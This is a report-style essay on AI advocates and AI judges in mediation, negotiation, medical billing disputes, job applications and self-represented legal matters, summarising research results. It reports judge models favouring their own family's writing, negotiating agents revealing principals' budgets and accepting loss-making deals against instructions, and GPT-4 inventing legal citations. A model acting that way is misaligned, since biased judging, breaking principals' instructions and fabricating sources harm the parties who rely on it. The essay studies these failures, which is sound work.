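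Xu and colleagues combined each large model with two small Llama models that showed little self-preference, and let the majority decide. GPT-4o's bias against human writers fell from 82% to 30%. Two judges choosing at random would have cut it to 41%, because they would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time. Much of the improvement could therefore come from random votes, which would also make the panel less responsive to the merits.

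Mixed panels are also less independent than they look. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and checked them against the majority of 100 people. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes is

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

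With r = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes for nine judges and about 1.7 for three. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The choice of panel members can also affect who wins. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from a candidate's family reached a different outcome from a balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of comparisons. This isn't all favouritism, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

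Feng, Wang and colleagues found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) that panels of judge models were 2–15% less inconsistent than their best member. Contradictions between the two presentation orders fell by 16% when a single judge wrote its criteria once and applied them to every comparison, which suggests that a service could get a similar benefit more cheaply. Both results are about consistency, so they don't show that the judges became less biased.

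### The same advocate for both parties

A service could instead give both parties the same AI advocate. Any bonus for that model's family, or for its usual length and tone, would then apply to both submissions. No experiment here tests this as a remedy for self-preference, but the bonus should cancel out if both parties use the advocate and do not rewrite its submissions with another tool.

Two copies of the same model might still be unequal advocates, because one party could run its copy for longer or the model might find one side's position more convincing. If the advocates also came from the mediator's model family, all three systems might miss the same point. Using advocates from a different family should reduce that risk, but Kohli's results suggest that many errors would still overlap.

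## Negotiations, claims and applications with AI on both sides

AI agents have bargained with each other over real goods, and hospitals and insurers in the United States both use AI when they argue over bills. No AI mediator decides these matters, but the people involved have money at stake, unlike in most experiments with AI judges.

### A market run by Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a market for its staff in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had a week and a $100 budget to post listings, haggle and close deals without checking with them.

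Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus versions was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants learned which version was real, and that the models differed, only after completing a survey.

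| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher (not significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large relative to the average price of $20.05. If the seller had Opus and the buyer had Haiku, swapping their agents would lower the price by about $5, a quarter of the average. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so neither buyers nor sellers as a group should have gained from the mismatches, but individuals did. The estimated price effects may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

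People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Another 28 participants each had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. In their rankings, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

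That may be right, but with 28 people, the difference would be statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred Opus. The participants were also ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and getting the right item may matter more than saving $2 on it. Even so, they could compare the results of all four markets, while a party to a dispute sees only one result. A mediation service should therefore not expect to learn from complaints which parties had weak advocates.

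### Losses to a stronger agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property in a simulation. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. Compared with a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the price by 1–2%, while replacing the seller instead lowered it by 7–14%.

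A small change in price can cause a large change in profit. If goods cost a seller 80% of the price, a 14% fall in the price removes 70% of the profit. The percentages come from only the 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect property deals.

Some losses came from plain mistakes. Buyers had instructions not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. The seller then moved its offers towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 12% of cases. If a homeowner tells her agent that she could pay up to $14,000, the agent could reveal that figure to the builder.

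### The same agent in different roles

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between newer models. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The two sides bargained over a quantity and a payment, which together determined the total profit and how they shared it.

The table shows the first model's share of that profit in four pairings. The last column averages its shares as buyer and as seller, so evenly matched models would each average 50%.

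| Pairing | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 52% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against GPT-5.2 | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66% | 41% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 beat a smaller model from the same family in both roles. Gemini 3 Pro had an equally large advantage over Qwen3-Max, although each was its company's leading model in the experiment. A party therefore can't reliably predict from a model's general ability how well it will bargain against another company's model.

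When both parties used the same model, the split still depended heavily on which model it was. Buyers took 91% of the profit when two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, and 38% when two copies of GPT-5.2 did. Both pairs played the same game, so the difference must come from how the models behave as buyers and sellers. Giving both parties the same AI advocate would remove any advantage from writing in the mediator's own style, but it could still favor one side, because the advocate might be much better at claiming money than at resisting a claim. A service could test for this by having the model argue both sides of the same disputes.

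In these two experiments, knowing that the other side is in a hurry seems to help an agent more than being told to be tough. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Liang and Xu instead told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side as the talks went on. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and between copies of each, buyers took about 67% of the profit when the deal lost value more slowly for them, and about 26% when it lost value more slowly for the seller.

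### What changes with a mediator

A mediator could prevent some of these losses. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The strongest models never did so when bargaining with copies of themselves, and did so in only three of 1,440 negotiations with each other. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on profits, and a mediator could run a similar check if each party told it in confidence the worst terms that party would accept. A mediator can also compare a claim with the exhibits. With fixed filing dates, such as those in the American Arbitration Association's service, a party would gain less by waiting for its opponent to run out of patience.

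The mediator is also a new target for persuasion. In the drainage dispute, suppose the builder would accept $9,000 or more and the homeowner would pay $13,000 or less. If the homeowner's agent obeys its instructions, the builder can't get more than $13,000, however skilled his agent is. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini exchanged roles, the effect was about 17 percentage points. A shift of that size in how the parties divide the $4,000 between their limits would be worth $680. An arbitrator, however, could award anything up to $18,000, whatever the parties' limits are.

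An opposing agent is instructed to resist, while a mediator is supposed to listen to both parties. Suttle and Lillis's judge models tended to side with the stronger advocate. If the mediator can only propose a settlement, a weak advocate should do less damage than in arbitration, because the parties can still refuse a bad offer if someone recognises it.

### AI in medical billing

In disputes over hospital bills in the United States, both sides use AI to argue over the same documents. A hospital turns the patient's record into billing codes, and more serious diagnoses can bring higher payments. The insurer may deny the claim or pay it at a less serious code (downcoding). For some treatments, doctors also need the insurer's approval beforehand, known as prior authorisation. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes hospitals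 and doctors using AI to prepare these requests and code their bills, while insurers use it to sort and evaluate the requests.

Hospitals and insurers disagree about who has the advantage. The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* (2026) quotes the chief financial officer of HCA Healthcare, a large hospital chain, describing its AI tools as a response to growing denials and underpayment. In Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026), a finance chief at another hospital group says all insurers use AI to look for claims to deny. An executive at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of US insurers, denies that they use AI in an equivalent way and calls the contest one-sided.

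Spending figures don't settle whether insurers or hospitals are investing more in AI. Channel NewsAsia's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* cites an estimate that healthcare organisations spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, only about $50 million of it by insurers. But it also reports that UnitedHealth, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026. These figures probably count different things.

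### Higher bills, but unclear accuracy

Insurers say AI-assisted coding is already raising their costs. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that more intensive coding had added $942 million to its plans' costs between 2023 and 2025. According to Infobae, the analysis found that complex cases exceeded the expected number by over 55,000, and linked about 70% of the extra billing to diagnoses without a corresponding change in care.

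The makers of the billing tools reply that hospitals used to leave out genuine diagnoses (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association calls the accusations against hospitals unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). An AI tool could raise the bill by finding a real condition in a blood test or by exaggerating a trivial result.

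The association's evidence on anaemia shows how hard it is to separate the two. Hospitals where coding had grown fastest diagnosed anaemia 38% more often than similar hospitals, but gave transfusions to a smaller share of those patients (16.9% against 19.3%). The insurers see this as a sign that patients were being diagnosed but not treated.

However, if the similar hospitals had diagnosed 100 patients, they would have given transfusions to about 19. The fast-growing hospitals would have diagnosed 138 and given transfusions to about 23. The 38 extra diagnoses therefore came with about four extra transfusions, roughly half the rate at the similar hospitals. This fits a mixture of genuine cases, mild cases that did not need a transfusion, and diagnoses that only added revenue. We can't tell from these figures how large each group was, or how much of the difference AI caused.

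Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* makes a similar argument about one extra diagnosis in maternity care, which it estimates added $22 million in spending. All these estimates come from insurers, who have an interest in paying less, though hospitals have an equally strong interest in defending the codes. An independent review of a random sample of the records could show how many of the added diagnoses were justified.

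### More activity on both sides

AI seems to make each side's work more efficient. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* reports the Peterson institute's finding that providers can submit more complete requests with less effort, and insurers can process more of them at a lower cost per decision. But the institute found no evidence that the average cost per claim had fallen. Participants in its discussions, including hospital and insurance executives, worried that AI would simply add more activity to the process. Contest models predict roughly this result when both parties can produce arguments more easily.

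Some insurers have responded to the higher codes by cutting payments across the board, but this might not restore fairness. Suppose two hospitals should each receive $100. One uses AI to raise its bill to $110, while the other bills $100. An insurer that suspects inflated bills cuts both by about 5%, paying roughly $105 and $95. Total payments are back to about $200, so the two sides' efforts cancel on average. But the hospital that didn't inflate its bill loses $5 to the one that did, which gives it a reason to buy the same software next year.

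A mediator that discounts every submission to correct for expected AI-assisted exaggeration would penalise the party that exaggerated least. To avoid this, it would need to check particular claims.

### Denials and appeals

Insurers' denials were rising before most hospitals had AI to contest them. *Clinical Denials*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that promotes an AI tool for appeals, puts the initial denial rate at 11.8% for 2024. The share of providers reporting that insurers denied at least 10% of their claims rose from 30% in 2022 to 38% in 2024 and 41% in 2025. Only 14% of providers used AI to manage denials. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from insurers' AI, and they are too early to show what happens once most hospitals use AI to contest denials.

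The vendor in that article claims that its system produced at least a 20% increase in the share of denials overturned. Even if this is accurate, it measures one side's gain, possibly against insurers that had not yet adapted.

Cheap AI might affect patients more by getting them to appeal. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that patients have historically appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and lost more than half of those appeals. That means fewer than five reversals per 1,000 denials. If a free tool persuaded patients to appeal 100 of those denials and only 30% of the appeals succeeded, 30 patients would have their treatment paid for, despite the lower success rate.

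Some insurers' first decisions are vulnerable to appeal. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans for older and disabled Americans, in which nearly 82% of the prior authorisation denials that were appealed were overturned. People probably appeal their strongest cases first, so that rate would not hold for all denials. The rate also covers a different kind of decision from the PYMNTS figure, so the two do not show a trend.

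AI on both sides has affected payments as well as administrative costs. Insurers' data suggest that payments to hospitals have risen, and insurers have started to cut them back. None of the figures measures whether insurers now pay more of the claims they should. The dispute was already expensive before AI became widespread. The American Hospital Association's *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025) cites an estimate that providers spent $25.7 billion on adjudicating claims in 2023.

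### When every applicant can write a good letter

Job applications show what can happen when good writing stops being informative. An employer, like a mediator, has to decide how much a well-written text reveals about the person who submitted it, although applicants don't usually argue against each other's letters as the two sides of a dispute would.

Tailoring an application letter to a job used to take effort, and better or keener applicants were more likely to make that effort. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable, and 70% of them write a tailored letter, compared with 20% of the rest. An employer who receives a tailored letter can be 78% confident that it came from a suitable applicant. If AI raises those rates to 95% and 90%, the employer can be only 51% confident, barely more than the 50% they would have without a letter.

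Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. Before language models became common, employers were willing to pay considerably more for a worker with a tailored application, but afterwards they were not. Using an economic model, Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications carried no information about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated, so they don't measure how much hiring has already changed.

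Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool on a large online labour platform. Workers with access to the tool wrote letters that matched the job more closely and got more replies from employers. Across the market, however, the correlation between a close match and a reply fell by 51%, and employers began to rely more on other evidence, such as a worker's past jobs.

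Xu and colleagues found that AI screeners prefer AI-written CV summaries, so a model might keep rewarding polished writing after it has stopped being useful evidence. A mediator should be able to turn to contracts and timesheets instead, as employers turned to work histories. This is harder when the dispute depends on a private conversation and each party's credibility. A consistent, detailed account might once have been some evidence of honesty, but an AI advocate can now help either party write one.

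### People without lawyers

Polished writing may have more influence when the recipient thinks a lawyer wrote it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI in their own legal matters. About 77% had used it to draft letters or documents. Some thought a formal letter had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one person said a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving the letter.

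Such a letter may work partly because it suggests that the sender has paid for advice and is prepared to sue. If landlords start to expect AI-written letters from everyone, that threat will probably become less convincing, for the same reason that tailored job applications lost value. A landlord could also use AI to check the letter's legal claims.

Owens and colleagues recorded what users said about the results. The paper's percentages correspond to the following numbers of posts, assuming that no post reported both a good and a bad result.

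| Opponent | Posts | Favourable result | Adverse result | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company or other institution | 68 | 31 (46%) | 2 | 35 |
| Person without a lawyer | 18 | 9 (50%) | 0 | 9 |
| Person with a lawyer | 31 | 8 (26%) | 2 | 21 |
| The state | 16 | 5 (31%) | 1 | 10 |

Owens and colleagues connect the lower figure against represented opponents to Galanter's argument that experienced, well-resourced parties have an advantage. That is plausible, and it resembles the pattern in the New Jersey wage disputes, where having a lawyer helped a party most when the other side had none. But most of the 31 posts about represented opponents gave no clear result, perhaps because those disputes were more serious and took longer, so the 26% is not a win rate. Only two of those posts reported an adverse result.

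The numbers are also small. Even if it made no difference whether the opponent had a lawyer, a gap as large as the one between 50% and 26% would appear by chance about one time in ten. People may be more likely to post about a success, and nobody checked their accounts against court records. Owens and colleagues did not compare these users with similar people who had not used AI.

A lawyer on the other side could still matter, because a lawyer has the training and the incentive to look up the cases an AI cites, while an opponent without one may simply give in. Only 17% of the posts described checking the AI's advice against another source, a professional or a second model, and 13% mentioned false or incorrect law or citations. One lawyer said that GPT-4 had invented nine of the ten cases it cited in a motion. A model mediator with access to a legal database could check citations for both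 parties, however well each was represented.

Court records would be a better test of whether AI helps people without lawyers, because they show how cases ended. To study AI on both sides, researchers would also need to know how each party prepared its filings. The Reddit study did not record whether opponents used AI, and some of the opponents' lawyers may well have.
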